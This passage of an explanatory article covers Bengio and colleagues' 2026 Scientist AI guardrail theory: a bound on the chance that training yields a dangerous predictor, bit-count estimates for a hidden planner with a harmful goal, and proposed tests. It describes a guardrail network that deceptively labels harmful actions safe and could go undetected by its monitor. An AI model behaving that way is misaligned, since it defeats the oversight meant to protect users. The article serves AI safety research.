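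The paper treats the remaining danger as a network that departs from the posterior by giving plausible explanations while labeling dangerous actions safe. Training penalizes such departures. But if Christiano's agents dominated the posterior, a network could give their answers without departing from it. The paper's definition of a dangerous predictor wouldn't reveal the problem, because it relies on the posterior's own estimate of the harm a predictor causes. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and that designers must check or assume that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. In 2025 they had also called for more research on hidden directives.

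### Ten thousand coordinated errors

The theorem itself concerns networks that differ from the posterior. It considers harms that require many coordinated errors, and puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on the claim that R and C are both small.

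To show how small R might be, the paper uses the example of a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

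Whether errors are independent matters because a goal can describe many errors more compactly than a list can. Specifying 10,000 independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, takes about 66,000 bits. A 2,000-bit planner with a 50-bit harmful goal could produce all of them, and would have a probability of about 10^−617 under a simplicity-weighted prior. If the network already had a planner for predicting people, adding the goal would take only 50 bits, for a probability of about 10^−15. That is still tiny, but it is far larger than the probability of 10,000 independent errors, and it doesn't shrink as the number of errors grows.

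Bengio makes a similar estimate for the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, choosing at random succeeds with a probability of 10^−200. He measures the agency needed to win by the logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits. The smallest engines that play chess well take 33,000 bits. If a Go program could be that small, it would take fewer bits than a list of the winning moves from 50 such games. Counting moves one by one therefore makes a consistently successful player look much less probable than it would be under a simplicity-weighted prior.

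It is unclear how much this affects real training, since networks don't reliably find the shortest description of their data, as the path-finding experiments showed. That failure could keep a network from learning either an honest theory or a hidden planner. Bengio and colleagues would include safety questions in the training data, so that approving dangerous replies raises the loss. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be more common than they expect if many networks with the same loss make the harmful errors.

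### Possible tests

Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a realistic network, but experiments could show that a claimed value is too low. The 2026 paper suggests training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it because the search might have missed them.

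Other tests would check whether the system distinguishes facts from what people say. Testers could ask whether a claim is true and whether a certain person would make it, then rephrase or translate both questions and check whether the answers stay consistent. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the system's unobserved variables might drift. For example, "the compound is safe" could come to mean "experts would call the compound safe". The two meanings would agree on most of the training data but differ where the experts are wrong.

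Bengio and colleagues don't want the final system to start from a pretrained language model, because such a model may have picked up human drives. They do suggest an early experiment that fine-tunes one on the new records and compares its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. Their 2026 paper is theoretical and does not show that current training methods would meet its requirements. In the abstract of his 2026 lecture *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio again proposes the system as a monitor that rejects dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.
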